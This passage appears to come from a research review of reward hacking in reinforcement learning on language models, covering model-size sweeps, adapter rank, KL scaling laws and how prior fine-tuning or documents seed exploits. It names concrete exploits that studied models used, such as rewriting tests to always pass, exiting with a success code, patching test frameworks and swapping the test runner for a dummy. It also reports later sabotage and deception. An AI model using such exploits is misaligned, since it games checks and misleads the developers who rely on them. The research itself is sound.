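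This subset is spread over nearly all the layers, and the changes are not confined to a few directions, so it does not seem to be a separate, smaller network whose size could be matched to width. The subset can also contain more parameters in a larger model, even if it is a smaller share of the total. After preference tuning, about 1.5 billion parameters (18.6%) had changed in an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, compared with about 3.4 billion (4.8%) in the 70-billion-parameter version.

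The count also depends on the number format used to store the weights. Many developers use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost in rounding. A weight of 0.02 would have to change by about 0.00008, but a typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. The training program usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes add up until they are large enough to alter the bfloat16 weights. This fits the finding in *Sparsity Curse* (2026) that the share of changed parameters grows as training continues.

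*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning favours certain weights regardless of rounding, and that low precision only makes this preference easier to see. Either way, the number of changed parameters results from the learning rate, the number format and the length of training, whereas experimenters set network width directly.

### Low-rank adapters as a capacity limit

An experimenter can, however, limit how much reinforcement learning is able to change. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

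W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant, and the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W contains 16.8 million weights, whereas a rank-1 addition has 8,192. Rank is the closest thing to a width setting that one can vary while keeping the same pretrained model.

If capacity limits learning, lower-rank adapters should learn less because they have fewer trainable parameters. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, found this in supervised training on large datasets. Learning slowed once the adapter ran out of capacity, which happened sooner at lower ranks. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, however, even rank-1 adapters did as well as training all the model's parameters.

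The article explains the difference by counting the information that rewards provide. A rollout may contain thousands of tokens, but its pass/fail reward provides at most about one bit. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 rollouts for each therefore provides at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to hold them.

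In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and its score on grade-school maths problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training with 13 parameters reached only 83%. The untrained model scored 88% in another of the paper's evaluations, so part of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. But on a set of mostly harder tests, training 196 parameters achieved 87% of the improvement that came from training all 7.6 billion. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance.

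One explanation Morris and colleagues offer is that the model already has the knowledge and only needs to change its style. If the same is true of exploits, the number of trained parameters should rarely decide whether a model hacks. However, these experiments used mathematics with exact answers and did not measure reward hacking, so they do not show how the exploit rate would change with rank.

One adapter experiment does show an abrupt drop in accuracy. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on hard mathematics at eight adapter ranks. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, then fell to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. On a graph, this drop looks just like the thresholds in the simulators.

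The collapse is a failure of training, not reward hacking. The reward was mainly for correct answers, so a model that gets nearly everything wrong also earns little reward. The rank at which training collapsed changed with the number of rollouts per training step, and rank 64 collapsed too with larger batches. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse with a different training recipe. A sharp fall in the true reward counts as a threshold for reward hacking only if the proxy reward stays high.

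### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The best-known early study of policy size and reward hacking in language models is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it measures optimisation by the distance between the trained policy and the starting policy. This distance is the KL divergence:

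KL(π, π₀) = E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the trained policy and π₀ is the starting policy. The average is over answers sampled from the trained policy, and the logarithm is natural. If training raises the share of answers that use an exploit from 10% to 90% and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is 0.9 · log 9 + 0.1 · log(1/9), or about 1.76.

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. Its score served as the true reward. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices and served as proxies. As the policy trained on a proxy, the true reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it followed the curve

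R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The peak lies where the slope is zero. The slope is a − b log d − b, so at the peak

log d = a/b − 1

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true reward peaks at log d = 1.5, a KL divergence of about 20. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b. Lowering b to 0.35 moves the peak to about 41, so a slightly better proxy can allow much more optimisation before the true reward falls.

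The formula also fixes the shape of the decline. Writing d* for the value of d at the peak, and substituting a = b(log d* + 1), gives

R(d) = b · d* · x(1 − log x), where x = d/d*

The constants only stretch the curve, so every curve of this type has the same proportions.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Double | 92% |
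| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

A policy that goes twice as far as it should loses only 8% of its gain. The decline is gradual, unlike the sudden drop in the merge example.

### Policy size in the scaling laws

Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, which means that a/b in the formula was nearly the same. The gap between the proxy reward and the true reward was also nearly the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The researchers had expected it to exploit the proxy faster.

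They warned that two sizes are too few to rule out a trend. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and suggested that this ability might bring phase changes that break the smooth curves. They did find a threshold in the amount of reward model training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger reward models did not need much less data to pass this threshold, although other findings inside OpenAI contradicted this.

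Later work has extended the curves without finding a jump. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the same formula fitted the results well. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting policy and began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to decline. Smaller models also relied more on answer length, a simple feature that often goes with good ratings.

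In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the law. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

Moving further from the starting policy helps until K reaches about log M, after which only more data raises the achievable gain. That gain grows slowly with data, since going from 10,000 to 1 million comparisons raises √log M by only 22%. Aouad and colleagues varied the reward model from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters but used a single policy, so their law does not describe the effect of policy size. Like the 2022 curve, it describes gradual change, with the gain levelling off at a limit set by the amount of data.

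These smooth curves average over many prompts, which can hide abrupt switches on individual prompts. The policies also wrote single answers for a reward model to score, so they could not use exploits such as rewriting a test.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) covers reward models that are language models and write out their verdicts. When the reward model reasoned before giving a verdict, the policy with 8 billion parameters peaked highest but began to decline after about step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the run. When the reward model gave its verdict directly, larger policies did better.

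This does not contradict the 2022 finding, because one study measures progress in training steps and the other in KL divergence. Here too, the stopping point could create an apparent size threshold, since at step 200 only the largest of the four models would be past its peak. The paper does not claim that greater capacity caused the earlier decline.

### Four model sizes and three rewards

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues varied model size and reward design together. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images and text, with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model saw an image and a question, and had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones.

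The simplest reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. The second also compared the answer's keywords with those in a reference answer. The third added points for mentioning visual evidence, also detected by keywords. A much larger model then judged which answers were reward hacking, such as refusals of harmless questions or invented details of the image. The table gives the share of such answers on clear cases.

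| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Form and reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Form, reference answer and visual evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, but they still hacked. Under the simplest reward, the largest model gave a worse answer than it had before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of cases. The better reward with the reference answer reduced this to 26.4%. The visual evidence made results slightly worse at every size, because a model could earn the points by naming objects without using them in its answer.

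From the smallest to the largest model, the hacking rate under the simplest reward fell by more than half, but the average loss of quality fell by only about a third, from 0.98 to 0.64 on a ten-point scale. With the reference answer included, average quality improved at every size but showed no steady trend across sizes. A falling hacking rate therefore does not guarantee that the true reward rises with model size.

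Yao and colleagues also tried an extreme reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. A model of any size can write one phrase, so capacity could hardly be the constraint. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, the effect of size depended on the training algorithm. With DAPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% as model size increased. With RLOO, it stayed at 67% to 68% and the average loss of quality grew with size. The share of harmless questions on which the model got worse rose from 79.5% to 86.1%.

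### Sweeps with no effect or the opposite effect

Results from other sweeps differ in direction. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 models to answer medical questions. A language model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and its verdicts became the reward. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that this checker newly marked as met and asked three stronger models whether the policy had really met them.

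The share of new passes that all three stronger models rejected depended heavily on the quality of the checker and hardly at all on the size of the policy. With a weak checker, the share was about 39% early in training and rose by about 25 percentage points by the end. The pattern was the same for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With a stronger checker, tested on the smallest policy, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

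*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* gives the clearest report of hacking increasing with model size, describing a "threshold-like pattern" in a coding environment. Hacking was visible only in models that also had a measurable ability, when tested directly, to predict what the grader would accept. Size would then matter through this ability, since a model that cannot predict the grader's verdict has little chance of exploiting it on purpose. Base models from three families, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, hacked at similar rates of 45% to 50%, so the behaviour is not specific to one family. The paper claims a threshold only for this environment.

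Comparisons of finished models are harder to interpret because the models differ in much more than size. *SpecBench* (2026) finds that stronger coding models have a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, whereas *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes larger models as more vulnerable. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which collects published trends, likewise lists conflicting results on reward hacking.

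The simulators' finding that true reward falls as networks grow therefore does not hold as a general rule. Even in the simulators, it fell in only five of the nine cases, so the contradiction is smaller than it seems. In the crossing model, either honest work or exploits can improve faster as language models grow. Size is more likely to help when good work earns a high reward, as with the reference answers in the image task, and may do harm when the grader has a weakness that takes skill to find.

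### Whether any sweep could reveal a threshold

The size sweeps in language models are much shorter than those in the simulators, which covered roughly 7 to 13 doublings of parameter count.

| Sweep | Policy sizes (billions of parameters) | Doublings covered | Effect of a larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2, 6 | 2.3 | Peak at almost the same KL divergence |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 1, 2.8, 6.9 | 2.8 | Less decline |
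| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 | 3.7 | Earlier decline with a reasoning reward model |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7, 14, 32 | 2.2 | No clear difference |
| Yao and colleagues | 2, 4, 8, 32 | 4 | Less hacking in the main experiment |

None of these five sweeps includes enough model sizes to settle the matter. In the image task, the hacking rate under the simplest reward fell by 14 percentage points between 4 and 8 billion parameters and by less than 1 point between 8 and 32 billion. That could reflect a narrow transition, a gradual one that levels off, or chance variation between training runs.

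A threshold could also lie above the table's range. The largest policy in the table has 32 billion parameters, while Thinking Machines puts today's leading models at more than a trillion, about five doublings larger. The lack of a jump up to 32 billion parameters is weak evidence about what happens over the next five doublings.

Existing models allow a better sweep. The Qwen2.5 family has seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, an average of 1.2 doublings apart. Training all seven in the same hackable environment, with several seeds each and enough steps for the small models to catch up, would test for a threshold about as finely as the simulator experiments did.

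Even that sweep would vary the starting policy as well as the size. The adapter experiments by Kazakov and Javat show that the starting policy can matter a lot at a fixed size. Their best results on the same hard mathematics problems were 84% with Qwen3 8B, 3.9% with Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% with Apertus 8B. All three models have about 8 billion parameters, but Qwen3 was pretrained on more than twice as much text.

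## Accounting for what the model knows before reinforcement learning

A comparison of language models of different sizes also compares different starting policies, because larger models usually learn more from pretraining. The simulators did not have this complication. Pan and colleagues' traffic agents began with random weights, so a wide network had learned no more about driving than a narrow one when training started. Pretraining often exposes a language model to text about unit tests, and about ways of cheating them, before it earns a reward for passing one.

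### How prior knowledge can create a size threshold

Reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only after the exploit has appeared in a rollout and earned a reward. The crossing model, in which a policy switches once an exploit earns more reward than honest work, leaves this step out. If the policy never tries the exploit, the size of its reward has no effect on training.

As a made-up example, suppose a training run has 100,000 rollouts, and the starting policy becomes ten times as likely to try an exploit with each doubling of model size.

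| Parameters | Chance of trying the exploit per rollout | Expected attempts in the run | Chance of at least one attempt | Expected attempts if fine-tuning raises the chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 2 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 4 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Nearly 100% | 1,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Nearly 100% | 1,000 |

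Without the fine-tuning, hacking would seem to require about 2 billion parameters. Running ten times as many rollouts would halve that figure, and fine-tuning would remove the threshold without adding parameters to any model. Real runs follow this pattern less closely, because one lucky attempt rarely changes a policy much. Still, a size threshold is hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports how often each starting policy uses the exploit.

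### A task with an exact true reward

*Countdown-Code* tests the effect of the starting policy in a small environment where a program can compute the true reward exactly. The model must combine a few numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It receives one Python file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the test. The model returns edited versions of both files, so it can change the problem or the test.

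The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem. A rollout counts as reward hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. On the problem above, one model tried a few sums without reaching 57, chose one that came to 175, and changed the target to 175. Another stopped attempting the arithmetic and rewrote the test to always return True.

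The researchers first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the arithmetic. One was among the four smaller models and the other among the four larger, so size does not explain which models hacked.

### The effect of a few bad examples

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers before reinforcement learning. To imitate this, the researchers collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Roughly 190 of these, or about 1.2%, passed because o4-mini had cheated when it could not find a solution.

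The researchers took the models that had resisted hacking, fine-tuned them on this data, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Every model still had a hacking rate near zero when reinforcement learning began, so a quick check at that point would have found little wrong. Hacking began to spread within 100 steps. The hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training, and their true reward fell as they hacked more. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B hacked in fewer than 20% of rollouts.

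A control run confirms that the bad examples caused the hacking. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same way but without those examples, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried on that model.

The apparent size threshold in these results, between 4 and 8 billion parameters with Llama 3.1 8B as an exception, may reflect a change in training method. The researchers trained all the parameters of the smaller models but used low-rank adapters for the larger ones. Another experiment shows that the apparent threshold also depends on the fine-tuning data.

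In that experiment, the researchers fixed the dataset at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. They tested three models, each with about 3 billion parameters.

| Model | Final hacking rate with 5% hacks | Final hacking rate with 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | About 80% | About 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | About 45% to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | About 45% to 52% |

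Llama 3.2 3B went from under 20% to about 80% with no change in size, which puts it in the range of the larger models. All three models began hacking latest with the 5% hack dataset. That dataset contains only 100 hacks, fewer than the roughly 190 in the original data, so the share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. But the original dataset also contained many more honest solutions, which may have made hacking less likely.

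The results for Qwen2.5-3B support the same conclusion. The model hacked in about 60% of rollouts after reinforcement learning alone, but less often after fine-tuning on data that included hacks. Most of that data was honest work, which probably made the model better at the arithmetic. In the crossing model, this kind of fine-tuning both raises the reward for honest work and introduces the exploit, and either effect can be larger.

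Prior training may also influence which exploit a model uses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been fine-tuned on o4-mini's hacks, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. The models also differ in size, so the fine-tuning data may not fully explain the difference in exploits.

### Teaching exploits through documents

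A model can also learn about an exploit by reading about it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) tested this in coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its own models. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat and were written to resemble ordinary pretraining text, then applied reinforcement learning. In another version, they described the exploits in the prompt instead.

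There were three exploits. The first ends the program with a success code before any test runs. The second returns an object that is treated as equal to whatever the test compares it with. The third alters the testing software so that it reports every test as passed.

The model learned to hack and then behaved badly in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research. The experiment shows that production environments can reward these exploits once a model knows about them, but not how capable a model must be to discover them unaided. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover exploits without documents or prompts.

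In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. They trained each model on about 70,000 documents about the same three exploits, briefly instruction-tuned it, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on competitive programming problems.

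The documents taught the models about the exploits but gave them little tendency to use that knowledge. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned one of the specific exploits 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. On coding problems without any hints, the trained models hacked very rarely, while the original models never did. This difference matters because reinforcement learning can make hacking more common only if it already happens occasionally.

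Both Olmo models then reliably learned to hack during reinforcement learning, and neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt also described the exploits, all four models learned. Size cannot explain why only the Olmo models learned without those descriptions, because the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model hacked and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model did not. The cause may not be the model family either, because Golechha and colleagues started the Olmo models from checkpoints taken before any post-training, whereas the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's full post-training process.

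*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it used the same model throughout and varied only the documents the model was first trained on. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and a prompt that hinted at the exploits. An honest solution could not pass these tests, so hacking always earned more reward and the model only had to try it. Some copies had first been trained on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses.

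The copies given the documents learned to hack faster and more reliably, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 steps. Among the runs that learned to hack, the final hacking rate was close to 100% with or without the documents. The documents contained both facts about the exploits and approval of them, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

The starting policy may also affect what else a model learns when it learns to hack. Jose and Stastny scored their models from 0 to 1 on misbehaviour such as deception and blackmail. Hacking models trained on the approving documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that were not. Golechha and colleagues saw misbehaviour in some tests but not others. Yudelson and Ivanov, who used no documents, found almost none, even though their models hacked often. The simulators cannot reproduce this effect, because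 a traffic agent that learns to block a ramp has no other tasks in which it could misbehave.

### Why model families differ

Two models that are equally able to use an exploit may differ in how often they use it unasked. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, measured both ability and unprompted use. The group built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed checker. A secure checker showed whether a solution really worked.

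Reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced hacking very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked for it. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of that gap came from genuine but faulty solutions that the flawed checker accepted.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to hack, each finding about 35% of the exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B was more inclined to hack, using exploits in about 25% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen 3 32B.

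This does not necessarily conflict with *Countdown-Code*, where Qwen3-8B became a heavy hacker after seeing few examples, because reinforcement learning strengthened an exploit that model had already seen, whereas EleutherAI tested unfamiliar exploits straight after fine-tuning. When *Countdown-Code* tested its trained models on HumanEval, a separate set of coding problems, Qwen3-8B also hacked less than its Qwen2.5 counterparts. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, 17% of Qwen3-8B's were hacks, compared with 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

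GPT-OSS models are not consistently more prone to hacking. They failed to learn it from documents in Golechha and colleagues' experiment, but Yudelson and Ivanov found that GPT-OSS 120B discovered exploits fairly easily without any documents. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied environments and introduced them in an order meant to encourage exploration. In one environment, the model replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always signalled success. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was less prone to hacking at the start and hacked less successfully, although the researchers also had more trouble finding good training settings for it.

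A model's tendency to hack therefore depends on the exploit, the prompt and the environment, so no single number can describe it. To isolate the effect of model size, an experimenter should measure how often each starting policy uses the exploits in the actual training environment, then fine-tune the policies to bring those rates closer together before reinforcement learning begins.

### When early competence narrows the search

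Prior knowledge can lead to reward hacking even if the model has never seen the exploit. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid puzzles from 2017 with a visible reward and a hidden one. These tasks are closer to the traffic simulator than coding is, because the agent moves one step at a time and each move changes what it sees next.

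In the Boat Race puzzle, the designers want the agent to complete laps, and it earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also earn points by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward counts the penalty either way.

Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In Boat Race, all four sizes settled on the back-and-forth exploit. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points of visible reward and almost no hidden reward, compared with a maximum hidden reward of about 50. In Absent Supervisor, the exploit also appeared at every size, but the larger models earned more hidden reward.

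| Model size | Visible reward in Absent Supervisor | Hidden reward in Absent Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion (two of three runs) | About 25 | About 10 |
| 14 billion (run stopped early) | About 40 | About 25 |

The two smallest models had a true reward near zero in this puzzle. True reward therefore rose with model size, unlike in the highway merge, even though the larger models kept using the shortcut.

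Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to initial competence. A language model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward from the start, so it finds the obvious exploit early, and training reinforces that exploit before the model has tried anything better. An agent with random weights would wander more at first. This competence was narrow. Before training, all four models could make sensible-looking moves but could not complete the tasks, and they scored near the bottom.

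Scoring individual steps instead of whole attempts did not fix the problem, and neither did showing the model more of its past moves. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit. A small bonus for varied output did not help, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent. The training algorithm compared only four rollouts at a time, which may have made the problem worse. If a model chooses the safer route in 1% of attempts, that route appears in only about 4% of these groups.

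The explanation is plausible, but a direct test would also train agents with random weights on the same puzzles. Çağatan and Zhao provide stronger evidence that the starting policy matters. They tested two versions of Qwen3 235B with the same number of parameters, without further training. In Boat Race, the version trained to reason at length had a hidden reward of 48, close to the maximum, while the standard version scored −9, and only 22 when the prompt told it to complete laps.

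### A common definition for simulators and language models

Laidlaw and colleagues include the starting point in their definition of reward hacking. Their test compares an agent's true return with that of a base policy, which they call a reference policy in the conference version. For a language model, the natural base policy is the model after supervised fine-tuning.

They also started training from the base policy in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators. Their traffic agents, unlike Pan and colleagues', therefore already imitated human driving when training began. Without a penalty for moving away from the base policy, these agents learned to block the ramp even though they could already merge, so the exploit does not depend on starting from random weights.

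The framework also gives a guarantee that applies in both settings. Let ΔR be the trained policy's gain in true return over the base policy, and ΔP its gain in proxy return, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. If the two rewards have a correlation of r under the base policy, then

ΔR ≥ (ΔP − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

The term χ² measures how far behaviour has moved from the base policy. It is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the squared change in each pair's frequency divided by its frequency under the base policy. Changes in actions that the base policy rarely takes therefore count heavily.

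Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model solves 50% of coding tasks, rewrites the test in 1% and fails the rest. The proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.98, so passing the test looks like an excellent proxy. After training, the model solves 10% and rewrites the test in 90%. This gives a χ² of about 80 and a ΔP of 0.98. The formula then gives a maximum loss of 0.81 standard deviations of true return, compared with an actual loss of 0.80.

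If the base model had never rewritten a test, the correlation would have been 1, but computing χ² would require dividing by zero, so the guarantee would not apply. The proxy therefore looks most trustworthy when the formula offers no protection against this exploit. Traffic has the same problem, because average speed is a good proxy partly because people hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, using a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. Without a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2. With the usual KL penalty, at the best strength they found, most of the five runs roughly matched or slightly beat the base policy. In one run, however, the model hacked its reward, and a judge preferred its answers to the base policy's only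 12% of the time. As in the traffic experiments, outcomes under the same settings could vary widely with the seed.

The shared definition has limits. Suppose a model solves 10% of tasks before training, and afterwards solves 40% and cheats on the other 60%. *Countdown-Code* would report a hacking rate of 60%. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, no reward hacking has occurred, because the true return has risen. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

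The language model experiment also scored single responses, so it did not test long tasks. In the glucose simulator, slightly smaller doses of insulin added up to dangerous glucose levels, even though the policy looked close to the base policy at each step. A KL penalty on individual actions can miss this kind of drift, which could also occur in a language model that uses tools over many turns.

The framework can identify reward hacking in both settings, but it does not predict the model size at which hacking begins. Repeating Pan and colleagues' width sweep with agents first trained to imitate human driving would show whether that training shifts or removes the merge threshold.

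## Matching training steps to RL compute within one run

Pan and colleagues also varied training time in Atari, and found that the true reward rose at first and then fell. A developer can use extra reinforcement learning compute on a language model in several ways, only one of which closely resembles that experiment.

### The parts of RL compute

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure the sampling in a training run by its total number of rollouts:

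rollouts = prompts per step × rollouts per prompt × steps

Multiplying this by the average tokens per rollout gives the amount of text the model generates.

| Part of RL compute | What more of it provides | Counterpart in the simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | More updates, each building on the last | Number of training steps |
| Prompts per step | More tasks behind each update | None, since each agent had only one task |
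| Rollouts per prompt | More attempts at a task before the policy changes | None that Pan and colleagues varied |
| Tokens per rollout | Longer reasoning, or more actions | Length of an attempt, which they did not vary |

The number of steps is the best match, as long as the other three parts stay fixed. In both settings, adding steps continues the same run, so each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. Atari researchers usually count steps in frames of play and language model researchers count them in updates, but the two counts grow in proportion when the batch size is fixed.

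Doubling RL compute by adding training steps can have a different effect from doubling it by adding rollouts per prompt. Cheng and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with 8 to 2,048 rollouts per prompt. With few rollouts per prompt, performance rose quickly and then levelled off. With more, it kept improving for longer, up to a limit that depended on the model and the problems.

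Generating rollouts also accounts for only part of RL compute. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides RL compute into generating rollouts, updating the policy and evaluating the reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from Xiaomi, gives a total cost of $2.6 million for a model with about a trillion parameters, with 43.8% spent on rollouts, 43.5% on updates and 12.7% on grading. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens.

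Wilhelm points out that larger models need more computation per token, so the same compute budget allows fewer steps or rollouts. Comparing a small and a large model at equal RL compute therefore varies training time as well as size.

### How performance grows with RL compute

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public study of long runs. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 7,400 steps, which took 100,000 GPU-hours.

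That is roughly the scale of a leading model from early 2025. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero also used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, on an older type of GPU. They add that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems they had held out from training. After an early period of fast improvement, it followed the curve

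R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the initial pass rate and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness. In one comparison, B was 2.01 for their preferred training objective and 1.77 for a common alternative. With B at 2, the model has made 10% of its gain at one third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid. The improvement is therefore spread over a ninefold increase in compute, or about 3.2 doublings.

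The curve is also predictable. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and the remaining 50,000 followed the extrapolation closely. In Xiaomi's run, the score on a software engineering benchmark also rose steadily with cumulative cost, from 58.4 to 72.6.

Neither result rules out sudden reward hacking, because both curves track average task success over many problems rather than the exploit rate. Khatri and colleagues tested the model only every 100 steps and left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. An exploit that spread in 20 steps would appear as a jump between two neighbouring points, or not at all.

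### The simplest growth law for an exploit

The odds of an exploit are the share of rollouts that use it divided by the share that do not. Their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is 0 when half the rollouts use the exploit, −2.2 when 10% do and −6.9 when 0.1% do.

Suppose that each training step adds the same amount s to the log-odds. If the exploit has an initial frequency of p, then after t steps

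log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) + s·t

The exploit reaches half of all rollouts when the log-odds reach 0, which happens at

t = ln((1 − p) / p) / s

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give a reason to expect this kind of growth. They analyse an idealised learner that has unlimited rollouts and receives a pass/fail reward. Its success rate ρ grows at the rate

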